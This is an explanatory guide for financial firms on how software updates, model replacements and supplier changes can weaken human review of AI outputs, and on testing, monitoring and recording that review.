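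Replacing a model can also reduce the number of cases that reach a reviewer, even if the threshold for review stays the same. Suppose a model scores each complaint from 0 to 1 for signs of hardship, and a second handler reviews any that score above 0.7. Under the old model, 80 of 1,000 complaints a month score that high. The new model ranks complaints just as well but gives lower scores, so only 30 do. The threshold in the bank's documents is still 0.7, but 50 fewer complaints a month get a second check.

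An update can weaken a review without removing it. When a firm changes its login system, permissions often reset, and handlers may no longer be able to open call recordings. Editing a prompt can hide just as much information from them. If a team leader adds "no more than 100 words" to shorten the summaries, the tool may start leaving out the calls. An update may also send reviewers far more cases than they can read.

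Finally, the reviewer may do everything properly, but the new system may not record it. The old system kept the draft she saw, her changes and the time of her approval, while the new one keeps only the final letter. Customers are no worse off at first, but the bank can no longer measure how often she corrects the tool, so it probably won't notice if she stops.

### Checks lost in a redesign

Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, is the best-known case of a redesign that removed manual checks. In the older process, a compliance officer investigated mismatches between a person's tax and welfare records, and could ask the employer for pay records before deciding whether the person owed anything. From 2015, the redesign left most of that work to the recipients. If they did not supply the details, the agency could spread the tax office's annual income figure evenly across the year and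 calculate a debt from that.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights produces false figures for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no job and was entitled to benefits. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes.

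Robodebt matched data by fixed rules and did not use AI. Staff did more of the work in the first version than in the online version that followed in 2016, and the agency changed the process again later, so the amount of human checking depended on the year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, a few of which would suit a bank. It told the agency to document which groups a process should exclude and, where possible, to write the exclusion mechanism into the technical specification. A rule that sends hardship cases to a second handler also needs to be in the specification, because a migration team works from that document and may never see the policy. The Commission also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff while a new programme is being designed, which would help a bank because handlers know which boxes in the old system actually made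 them stop.

Another recommendation was to remove any feature that lets a vulnerability indicator expire automatically. If an update makes a bank's hardship flags lapse after 12 months, the flags only start disappearing a year after release, when nobody connects the loss with the update.

In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant program while installing new software. The program made millions of mistaken trades and cost the firm $440 million within 45 minutes, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The case resembles an update that removes a human review step, but is not quite the same. The installation changed what the system did, but nobody approved such trades one by one, so there was no such step to remove.

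TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* includes an anecdote from Robert Kirk, who runs an AI consultancy. Staff at a large broker-dealer spent months agreeing a list of words and phrases that its email review system should flag. The firm then added a language-processing platform, and one of its functions, once enabled, flagged emails well beyond the agreed list. The system produced millions of flags, far more than staff could read. The firm shut it down but still had to review the emails. Kirk does not name the firm, so readers cannot check the account. Firms that find a gap in their own review have little reason to publicise it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens.

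### A model that leaves on the supplier's timetable

OpenAI set 14 October 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex for subscribers. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could keep using the model through the API, which lets a firm's own software call it. Jin (2026), in the Russian report *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, adds that the change also covered Business and Enterprise plans, and that users would have to update saved settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts. Both reports appeared in mid-September, which left users about four weeks.

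If the bank's complaint handlers summarise letters with a custom ChatGPT agent that runs on GPT-5.5, they will need a different summariser on 14 October, whether or not anyone has tested one. A bank that calls the same model through the API can choose when to switch, until the supplier withdraws the model there too. A firm therefore needs to know both which model it uses and how it accesses it.

Some new features come with less than four weeks' notice. In April 2026 Google gave its Gemini assistant default access to every Workspace user's Gmail, Drive, Chat and Calendar. TechTarget reports that the feature went live within one to three days of the announcement, and that switching off a single data source could take up to 48 hours. A firm whose change committee meets once a month would have discussed the feature only after it went live.

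### What supervisors expect

The main US guidance on models is *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Bankers know it as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 or by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 26-2. It replaced 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

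The guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, including for models a bank buys from a supplier. But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also said they would not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, and they expected it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's scope leaves two gaps for human review. The guidance applies when a bank replaces the statistical model behind its credit score, but not when it replaces the language model that writes its credit memos. It also excludes simple rules that involve no statistical or economic theory. A rule that sends every complaint scoring above 0.7 to a second handler fits that description, so a bank's list of models may include the model that produces the score but not the rule that decides who sees the case.

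In April the agencies promised to ask for comments "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. They had apparently not done so by mid-November, when Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) set out the regulatory background without mentioning such a request. In a separate request, the FDIC has asked how it should examine banks' information technology, including their experiments with new tools, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

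The OCC has partly filled the gap itself. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, is a framework for examiners who look at banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". It creates no new requirements. The OCC suggests that controls could be tighter where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

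Several of the OCC's suggestions concern updates. According to Steptoe, the framework recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with new models, prompts or suppliers' modifications. Giving an agent wider permissions can also increase the risk even if the model stays the same. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what a system can do and when a person must review its work. The OCC would like those limits to be testable. It also says that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable, so a correct rejection letter that nobody approved could still count as a failure.

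In October, US regulators asked banks, among other things, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank can shut down autonomous systems, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way, whether or not the software uses AI. Contracts for critical services must also require suppliers to report developments that could materially affect their ability to deliver the agreed service. If a tool runs without faults but starts omitting more facts from its summaries, the supplier might not have to report it, so a firm needs to add its own clause to cover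 such changes.

UK rules on operational resilience require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services and keep disruption within set limits. These rules are poorly suited to preventing the loss of a review step, because leaving complaints unchecked does not disrupt the service. Internal approval of changes may not help much either. When the FCA reviewed technology change at UK firms in 2021, it found that the committees responsible approved over 90% of the changes they considered, and that some had rejected none in a year.

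The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk. It also led Project MindForge, in which 24 institutions, including DBS, HSBC and Google Cloud, worked on a handbook. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook covers suppliers who, without a firm's approval, add AI to a product that had none or change AI the firm already uses. The handbook first advises firms to find out which suppliers' products contain AI and to ask the suppliers directly, particularly when a contract comes up for renewal.

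### What to ask of suppliers

A bank cannot test a change it has not heard about, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes. Listing the changes that count is safer than requiring notice of "material changes to the service", because that wording leaves the decision to the supplier, who may regard a new model as routine maintenance. The list should include a different model, a new AI function, a new default, altered permissions, a change in what the system logs, and a new company that processes the data.

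The notice period for an update has to be longer than the time needed to test it. Suppose the bank reruns 300 old complaints through a new summariser and reviewers spend 20 minutes comparing each summary with the file. The comparison takes 100 hours, or about a week and a half for two people. The bank also needs time to fix what they find and test again, so it probably needs six weeks' notice, which is more than users of GPT-5.5 got.

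TechTarget lists other terms that customers now negotiate, such as approval before the supplier introduces certain AI functions, limits on outside access to data, and audit rights. Kirk points out in the same article that a supplier can remove or rename a setting in a later release without breaching the agreement, but a commitment in the contract continues to apply. For a review step, the useful commitments are that the supplier will keep the client's approval settings through every update, leave new functions off until the client turns them on, and keep the old version available for a fixed time. Where a supplier runs an AI agent for the bank, Mayer Brown also recommends that the contract specify exactly when the agent must stop and ask a person.

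Fintech News Singapore claims that most suppliers will accept a notice clause if asked, but gives no figures. A large bank may well get one, but a small insurer on a standard subscription probably can't change the contract. The MindForge handbook suggests alternatives when a supplier will not disclose enough, including testing the product independently and having an outside auditor confirm its controls. It also covers indemnities, under which the supplier promises to pay for certain losses, but these do little to prevent them. A firm that can get neither notice nor a stable version should not use the tool for decisions that are hard to reverse.

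In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 35% of 230 US banking professionals named continuing monitoring as the hardest supplier risk to manage, ahead of transparency at 27%. Notice of updates would not solve that problem alone, because someone at the bank has to read it. Notices often go to whoever signed the contract. That person may have left, or may work in procurement and not know that a review depends on the affected setting.

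### A register and a list of triggers

Each review point needs an owner and an entry in a register that links it to the software it depends on. The owner should be someone who runs the process, rather than the manager of the upgrade project, who has a deadline to meet. Suppliers' notices go to the owner, and no change goes live without the owner's agreement.

| | Complaint rejection | Loan approval | Board paper |
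|---|---|---|---|
| Must not happen without approval | A rejection letter goes out | The bank makes an offer or releases money | The paper reaches the directors |
| Owner | Head of complaints | Head of credit | Company secretary |
| Reviewer must be able to open | Calls, letters, account notes | Accounts, contracts, bank statements | Due-diligence report |
| Depends on | Letter status, hardship threshold, access to recordings | Link to the signing service, lending limits | Publishing rights in the board portal |
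| Normal level | Every rejection, with 80 in 1,000 complaints going to a second handler | Every loan | Every paper |

The last row gives the bank its only baseline for comparison after an update. Without it, if the number of second checks fell from 80 to 30, the drop would look like the result of a quiet month.

The register will have gaps at first. An Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives in February 2026, which TechTarget cites, found that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. A review point may also depend on a spreadsheet or shared mailbox that no central list includes. Reviewers can usually point these out when asked to go through a case step by step.

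The firm also needs a list of changes that trigger a test. The list should include changes made by its own staff, because a team leader who shortens a prompt is unlikely to think of the edit as a software release.

| Change | Look first for | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New default or function | A missing or late approval | Try to finish a case without approval |
| Replaced model | Fewer or more cases reaching the reviewer | Rerun old cases and count the referrals |
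| Edited prompt | Facts missing from the summary | Rerun old cases and compare them with the files |
| Reset permissions | Reviewers locked out of sources, or staff who can approve their own work | Log in as each type of user |
| Workflow migration | All of the above, and missing records | Run every test and retrieve a finished case |

A security patch sometimes cannot wait for a full set of tests. The firm can install it at once and test the review step the same day by trying to finish a case without approval. This test takes about an hour.

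### Trying to get past the review

In the simplest and most useful test, a tester creates a complaint from an invented customer, takes it to the point of rejection and tries to send the letter without the handler's approval. If the letter goes out, the review point has failed, whatever the settings page shows.

Staff normally follow the intended route, so the tester should look for other routes that skip the review. Can a team leader close 50 cases at once? Does the system send the letter if nobody responds for five days? What happens if someone edits the letter after approval, reopens a closed case, or signs in as the deputy? For a loan, the tester can try to release the money from the payments system without using the memo tool. Most of these tests belong in a separate test system, but permissions there often differ from those in the live one, so the firm should repeat a few tests live,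 with an invented customer and an address it controls.

Rerunning old cases finds a different kind of fault. The firm keeps a set of closed cases whose important facts it already knows, such as the bereavement that an adviser's note left out or the one-off grant in the joinery company's accounts. It runs them through the old and new versions of the tool and compares the results. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so it should run each case more than once.

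Comparing total failures can mislead. Suppose the old version leaves out a crucial fact in four of 100 cases and the new version does so in seven of the same 100. Both fail in three cases, so only the old version fails in one and only the new version fails in four. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 38% of the time. The bank can't conclude much from these numbers, but it can read the four new failures. If all four concern phone calls, the new version probably has a fault in how it handles them.

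Reviewers should work through some of the new drafts as well, because they can miss more errors even when the updated tool makes fewer. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 16 errors in 1,000 summaries from the old version. If the new version makes errors in 3% of summaries instead of 4%, but writes so smoothly that reviewers catch 40% of the errors instead of 60%, they will miss 18. Seeding errors in the new drafts would show whether the catch rate has fallen.

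### How many tests are enough

If 60 attempts to get past the review all fail, it is tempting to conclude that the review is safe. How much they prove depends on how often the system lets a case through:

chance that every test comes back clean = (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

If the system lets 5% of cases through without approval, the chance of 60 clean tests is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if all 60 tests are clean, the bank can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. But if the system lets 1% through, the chance of 60 clean tests is 55%, so the bank would more often than not miss the fault.

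| Tests, all clean | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Unapproved letters per 1,000 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | Up to 50 |
| 100 | About 3% | Up to 30 |
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 1 |

A quick way to get these figures is to divide three by the number of tests. They apply only if the tests are independent and resemble the real cases. Sending the same invented complaint through the same screen 300 times is close to doing one test, because a fixed rule gives the same result each time.

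The right number of tests therefore depends on what could go wrong. If a fixed rule holds the letter back, the firm should test every combination of channel, product and type of user once. Four channels, five products and three types of user make 60 combinations. If all 60 tests pass, that is good evidence that each combination works, and another 240 tests would add little. If an AI model selects the cases that need a person, the result can depend on the wording of a letter, so the firm needs a large and varied sample. Three hundred real complaints from the past year would be better than 300 that one tester wrote in a week.

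A single failed test also has to count as a failed round. A team under pressure may explain the failure away and run another 60 tests. A system with a 5% failure rate has a 4.6% chance of passing one round, but a 21% chance of passing at least one of five rounds. The team should find the cause, fix it and start the tests again.

### Releasing the change and being able to reverse it

Even a careful test misses things, so the firm should release the change to a small group first. The bank could give the new version to one team that handles 250 complaints a month. At the normal rate, about 20 of these would go to a second handler. If only seven do, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the bank has found the fault after perhaps a dozen customers missed their second check. It can trace those customers and have their complaints checked.

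Before starting, the firm should decide what would make it stop. The triggers might be any letter sent without approval, a fall of a third in referrals, or reviewers who cannot open the sources. The firm also has to name who can order the reversal, including at weekends.

Going back to an earlier version is easy only if that version still exists. Once a supplier has withdrawn a model, the fallback may be to work without the tool. Suppose handlers take 30 minutes on a complaint without a summary and 20 with one. At 1,000 complaints a month, working without summaries would take another 167 hours, roughly the time of one full-time handler or slightly more. The bank should know where those hours would come from. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told American Banker that stopping a system mid-task without a fallback can itself cause an incident. He recommends slowing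 it down, restricting it or adding human review before stopping it completely.

The headline of that article has helped to spread the idea that 72% of banks have no way to switch off their AI, but the survey behind it doesn't show how many banks are in that position. In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 respondents in which of four areas of incident response their institution was least prepared. The 72% combines the roughly 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators with the 34% who chose "kill-switch protocols", the procedures for shutting a model down. Everyone had to choose an area, so even respondents from well-prepared banks added to one of the totals. The respondents were also individuals, and the question was not about whether their banks had a kill switch. In a press release the following month, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as people who said that such protocols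 "aren't in place", and the headline then went further. The survey does suggest that many bankers are uneasy about shutting AI down.

An off switch that nobody has used may not work. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that banks need a rehearsed plan covering who has the authority to act, what triggers it, what the fallback is and who informs the regulator and the customer. The pilot is a good time to rehearse. The bank can switch the new version off for a morning and check whether handlers can still find the files and whether half-finished cases still wait for approval.

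Four to six weeks after the full release, the owner should try again to finish a case without approval and compare the number of referrals with the register. By then temporary permissions have expired, staff have found shortcuts and the supplier may have sent another update. Kirk also advises firms to check how settings have changed over time, because a setting that is correct today may earlier have been wrong for a fortnight. If it was, the owner needs a list of the cases that went through during that time, and someone has to review them.

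## Keeping evidence that the review took place

A firm needs to record which version of the tool handled each case and who approved the result. Otherwise it can't trace the affected cases if an update switches off a review for a fortnight. A bank needs the same records when the ombudsman asks about one complaint a year later. To find out whether its reviewers generally catch errors, it also needs to measure their results across many cases.

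The law firm Jones Walker points out that people use "control" to mean the rule in a policy, the mechanism that puts it into effect, or the evidence that the mechanism operated. In the overdraft complaint, the rule is the bank's promise that a person reviews every rejection, the mechanism is the setting that holds back the letter, and the evidence is whatever the bank stored about this customer's case.

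A promise to review AI outputs is the easiest evidence to produce. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study of organisations that use AI. Of these, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO concludes that oversight varies widely. The figures are self-reported, so they don't show how many organisations could prove that they checked.

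### What an approval click proves

An approval click proves only that someone using a handler's login pressed a button at a certain time. The record is the same whether the handler spent half an hour reading the call transcripts or approved the draft while talking to a colleague.

A signature can be weak evidence of review, and the best-known example is from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PXDX system, which compared claims with a list of the tests the company accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient files.

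Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could use the system to reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

An auditor who checked Cigna's PXDX denials for a doctor's signature could have passed them all. The speed at which doctors cleared cases was better evidence of whether they had reviewed them, and Cigna already tracked it in monthly scorecards sent to its doctors. PXDX worked from a fixed list, not a language model, but a bank that stores only approvals would also lack good evidence that a review took place.

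### What a review record should hold

A review record should show someone who was not there what material the reviewer had, what they did with it and why. The example below is for the invented bereavement complaint, in which the AI summary left out the death of the customer's husband and recommended rejecting her complaint about loan charges. The names and times are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
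|---|---|
| Complaint | Late-payment charges on a personal loan. Letter received 8 July 2026, but she first complained by phone on 11 May |
| AI output as first produced | Summary and draft letter of 9 July, 09:05, stored unchanged. Recommends rejection, finds no vulnerability |
| Model and prompt | Supplier's model, June 2026 version. Complaint-summary prompt, version 14 |
| Sources the tool used | Letter, loan account, loan agreement, advisers' notes |
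| Reviewer and authority | Priya Shah, complaint handler. Can uphold or reject, and pay up to £500 |
| First view, before seeing the AI output | "She says we promised to sort this out in March. Need to read that call." |
| Sources the reviewer opened | Letter, account, agreement, advisers' notes, transcripts of 3 March and 11 May |
| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:32 |
| Changes | Outcome from reject to uphold. Start date from 8 July to 11 May. Vulnerability from no to yes. New letter |
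| Reasons | "She told us on 3 March that her husband had died. We promised a form and no charges until it came, and never sent it. The March charge came before the call, so I am refunding it as goodwill." |
| Second handler | Tom Reid, same authority. Read both transcripts and agreed at 11:15, because of the missed payments |
| Final text | Letter sent 9 July, 11:40, stored as sent. Payment of £284 |
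| Follow-up | Told the tool's owner that the summary relied on an adviser's note instead of the call |

The bank can use the two rows on sources to search for other complaints that the tool summarised with version 14 of the prompt and without the call transcripts. If the bank had stored only the final letter, it would have a correct decision but no record that the tool had recommended the opposite.

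The record needs to identify the model version as well as the product, because a supplier can replace the model and keep the product's name. FINRA's latest oversight report describes monitoring that includes keeping prompt and output logs and recording which model version the firm used, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The record also needs to show what authority the reviewer had on the day of the review, since limits change and people move jobs.

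Software can fill in most of this record. The handler has to write only the first view and the reasons, about 60 words here. Writing these down also helps to meet the ICO's draft advice to record how a human took part. Reviewers should not be able to edit an entry after the decision. If Shah later realises that she misread a date, she adds a dated correction, and the original entry stays.

The record for the joinery company's loan would contain the draft showing debt-service cover of 1.29 times, the analyst's removal of the £90,000 grant, and the committee's reasons if it lends despite the true figure of 1.20. The most useful part of the record for the insurer's board paper is the list of pages in the due-diligence report that the reviewer used to check each claim.

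A low-risk case needs much less. Suppose the tool also drafts the letters that acknowledge complaints. The whole record could read:

*Acknowledgement letter, 8 July 2026, 14:20. Draft and sent version stored. Acknowledgement prompt, version 3. Dan Cole, complaints assistant. Corrected the branch name.*

Reviewers don't have to give reasons for minor corrections, such as fixing a branch name. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* likewise asks for more detail when a use is higher-risk. It also says that reviewers should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this," before they release anything. Asking reviewers to confirm this may well make them pause, but a stored "yes" shows only that they clicked it.

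### Evidence that reviewers find errors

Even a thousand complete records do not show whether reviewers catch most errors. Five measures can help show this, and each has a different weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever change anything, and whether that shifts after an update | Whether they changed the right drafts |
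| Review time | That a review was too short to be real | That a long review was careful |
| Seeded-error results | How many planted mistakes reviewers find | How many real mistakes they find, if those are of other kinds |
| Independent re-review | Roughly how many drafts needed changing, and so the catch rate | Errors that the second reviewer also misses |
| Complaints upheld later | Particular mistakes that got through, and their causes | Mistakes that nobody challenged |

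Review time is most useful for disproving a claim that someone read all the material. A handler who approved a draft 40 seconds after opening the transcript of a ten-minute call did not read the whole transcript. An hour with the file open doesn't prove that the handler read everything, because they may have been away from their desk.

Catch rates measured with seeded errors are less exact than they look. If reviewers find 12 of 20 seeded errors, their measured rate is 60%, but their true rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A team that scores 60% one month and 45% the next has not necessarily got worse. The bank should combine several months of results before judging a team, and it needs far more seeded errors to compare individuals.

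Complaints upheld later are the least complete evidence. In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If that estimate was right, 300,000 denials would lead to about 15,000 appeals, and the company would learn nothing from the other 285,000. A bank likewise learns nothing from customers who accept a polite rejection.

Re-review can reach those silent cases if the second reviewer is independent. ProPublica reported that Cigna had denied a patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. One case is little evidence of how often Cigna's internal appeals failed, but it shows why a bank should not let a handler's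 team check its own work.

A firm can combine the measures to decide what to investigate. In 2019 the ICO advised that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report, a legal blog. The advice predates the current UK articles on automated decisions, but combining the measures is still sensible because frequent agreement alone may only mean that the tool is good.

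### Estimating the catch rate from 200 drafts

Suppose reviewers changed 10 of the 2,000 complaint drafts they saw last quarter, an override rate of 0.5%. The head of complaints says the tool is excellent. To check, the bank picks 200 of the drafts at random and gives them to experienced handlers from another team, who see the original drafts and the case files but not the first reviewers' decisions. They find 8 drafts that needed changing.

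Drafts that needed changing: 8 ÷ 200 × 2,000 = 80

Catch rate: at most 10 ÷ 80, or about 12%

The rate is "at most" 12% because the calculation counts all ten changes as caught errors. If three of them only improved the wording, the reviewers caught seven of about 80 errors, or 9%. The bank can find out how many changes corrected errors by reading all ten in an afternoon.

A sample of 200 leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 8 errors in 200 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty drafts is about 1.7% to 7.7%, or roughly 35 to 155 of the 2,000. The highest possible catch rate is then between 6% and 29%. Even at 29%, reviewers missed about seven errors in ten, so the bank already knows enough to act.

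At 20 minutes a draft, the check takes 67 hours. Making the range half as wide would take about 800 drafts and 267 hours. It would be better to spend the extra 200 hours finding out why reviewers miss so much, unless the result is close to a level that would change the bank's decision.

The second group of handlers can also be wrong. If they found only 80% of the faulty drafts in the sample, the true total is closer to 100 than 80 and the catch rate is at most 10%. If they were too strict and three of their eight objections were matters of taste, the total falls to 50 and the catch rate could be 20%. The bank should write down what counts as needing a change before anyone opens a file, and have two people check some of the same drafts to see how often they agree.

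The sample has to consist of drafts as they stood before review, because good reviewers remove errors from the final letters. For example, if one team's tool makes 80 errors in 2,000 drafts and its reviewers correct 60 of them, then 20 faulty letters go out. The same number go out if another team's better tool makes only 20 errors in 2,000 drafts and its reviewers correct none. A check of 200 final letters would find about two faulty ones in either case, so it could not distinguish a catch rate of 75% from one of zero.

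The bank needs the original draft to tell whether a reviewer's change corrected an error or introduced one, since reviewers sometimes spoil good drafts. It can't reliably work out how many errors the drafts contained by adding the reviewers' changes to the errors in the final letters, because that treats every change as a successful correction. If the system overwrites the draft when the handler starts typing, the bank can't recover it later.

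Counting the first reviewers' changes across all 2,000 drafts gives a much more precise estimate of their catch rate than looking up how many of the eight faulty drafts they changed, because it uses more of the data the bank already has. If they had changed one of the eight, their true catch rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 53%.

### The US framework and its examples of evidence

American firms can draw on the long list of suggestions in the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. It adapts a general AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and over 100 financial institutions took part in the work. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the framework as a way to embed accountability and transparency in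 decisions about using AI. The framework is not mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

The Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF has 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm should achieve. For each objective, a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of "effective evidence", according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). A firm first answers a questionnaire to establish its stage of AI adoption. The number of objectives that apply ranges from 21 at the earliest stage to all 230 at the last.

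A bank should be careful with the questionnaire. The second-earliest stage describes AI that does only non-critical tasks and handles no sensitive data. A tool that summarises complaints processes letters that mention bereavements, debts and illnesses, so a bank using one probably belongs in a later stage with more objectives to meet, even if the tool seems like a minor office aid.

The objectives follow NIST's numbering. Oregon's template links its review requirements to GOVERN 3.2, which covers how people oversee AI, and to MANAGE 4.1, which covers monitoring that includes appeals and overrides. So someone setting up a review could start with the objectives under those two headings instead of reading all 230.

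Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* argues that treating the framework as compliance guidance understates its importance, because many controls call for specific evidence that should withstand an audit or a supervisor's review. The law firm also expects state regulators to use the framework as a guide to emerging good practice. KPMG, which contributed to the framework, more cautiously describes its examples of evidence as illustrative, meant to show that a firm has implemented a control and adheres to it. Reviewers can follow a procedure exactly and still catch only 12% of the errors, so a firm also needs evidence of the share they catch.

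The framework also lists SR 11-7 as a source, the model-risk guidance that regulators replaced two months after the framework came out. A bank that cites the framework in its own policy should check that the rules behind each objective still apply.

### How long to keep the records

No single rule in the UK, the EU or the US sets a retention period for records of human review. The period depends on what the AI output was for.

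| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| UK complaints, under the FCA's rules | Three years after the firm receives the complaint, or five for most investment business |
| US consumer credit applications, under Regulation B | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
| US business credit applications, under Regulation B | 12 months, or 60 days if the business had revenue above $1 million |
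| Written complaints to US broker-dealers | Four years |
| US broker-dealers' business communications | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
| Other records under FINRA rules with no set period | Six years |
| Logs of high-risk systems, under the EU AI Act | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

The UK complaint rules require a firm to keep a record of the complaint and the measures it took to resolve it. In the bereavement case, the three-year retention period runs from the phone call of 11 May, not from the letter. FINRA's *4513. Records of Written Customer Complaints* similarly requires a record of the action a broker-dealer took. Neither mentions AI, but if a handler relied on an AI summary to decide a complaint and the firm didn't keep that summary, it will find it hard to explain what it did.

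Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application, and the reasons it gave for a refusal. This requirement arguably covers an AI-drafted memo that a credit officer relied on. For a business with revenue above $1 million, the retention period increases from 60 days to 12 months if the business asks in writing for the reasons or for the lender to keep the records. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, it must keep the relevant records until the matter ends.

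According to FINRA's *Books and Records*, broker-dealers must keep accurate and complete copies of their records and protect them from alteration throughout the retention period. The default period is six years. If a record relates to an account, the six years start when the account closes, so the firm can end up keeping the record for much longer.

The AI Act's six-month retention period applies to logs that the system generates automatically and that the bank controls. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer. The duty to keep logs is among the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027. A log of what the system did will often omit what the reviewer read or thought, so it cannot replace a review record.

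These are minimum periods, and some are too short to be useful. An American bank lending to a company the size of the joinery could in principle delete the file 60 days after approving a five-year loan, well before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay. It would do better to keep the memo and its review record until the loan ends.

### What the evidence costs

The ICO lists record keeping among the continuing costs of using automated decisions, but attributes most of that cost to the legislation and little to its own guidance. Storing the records is cheap. Keeping them places a larger burden on staff and customers, and sometimes weakens the firm's position in court.

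A log that records when Priya Shah opened each transcript also records when she took a break. If managers use it to rank handlers by speed, as Cigna's scorecards allowed, a log meant to show careful review will give handlers a reason to hurry. Ranking them by time spent would be no better, because they would learn to leave files open. A firm can limit these problems by reporting times for whole teams and looking at one person's log only when something specific has gone wrong. It also needs to tell staff what it collects and why, because data protection law covers their data as well as the customers'.

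For customers, the risk is that the firm keeps too much for too long. UK and EU law allow a firm to keep personal data only as long as it needs to. The bereavement record describes a death and a family's money troubles. The AI tool's prompt log may also hold the whole letter, and the supplier may have kept a copy. The review record can link to the letter and the transcripts instead of copying them, but then the bank must keep those for as long as the record. If it deletes phone calls after 12 months, a link to the March call will no longer work in year two. When the period ends, the bank should delete the record and the linked copies together, unless a dispute is still open. It can keep the catch rate and other totals without anyone's name.

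Lawyers may worry that a court will order the firm to disclose these records, so that the customer's solicitor could obtain the first draft that recommended rejection and the handler's frank reasons. Some of this will be embarrassing, but a draft that a handler corrected is good evidence that the review was real. A firm that has deleted its drafts cannot show this for any of its reviews. Records are dangerous when they show that a handler reported a fault in the tool and nobody acted. The remedy is to act on such reports, because deleting them once a claim is likely could do far more damage than their contents. Requests for legal advice should go in a separate file, so that the firm does not lose the right to keep them confidential.

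When reviewers must record reasons, they start writing for the auditor, especially if an audit checks only that the reasons box is full. This is the hardest drawback to notice, but a manager can test for it by taking the reasons from ten similar complaints, removing names and amounts, and asking a colleague to match each one to its file. Shah's reasons would be easy to match because they mention a promise and a missing form. "I have considered all the evidence and agree with the recommendation" would fit any of the ten, so the bank would lose nothing if it stopped collecting it.
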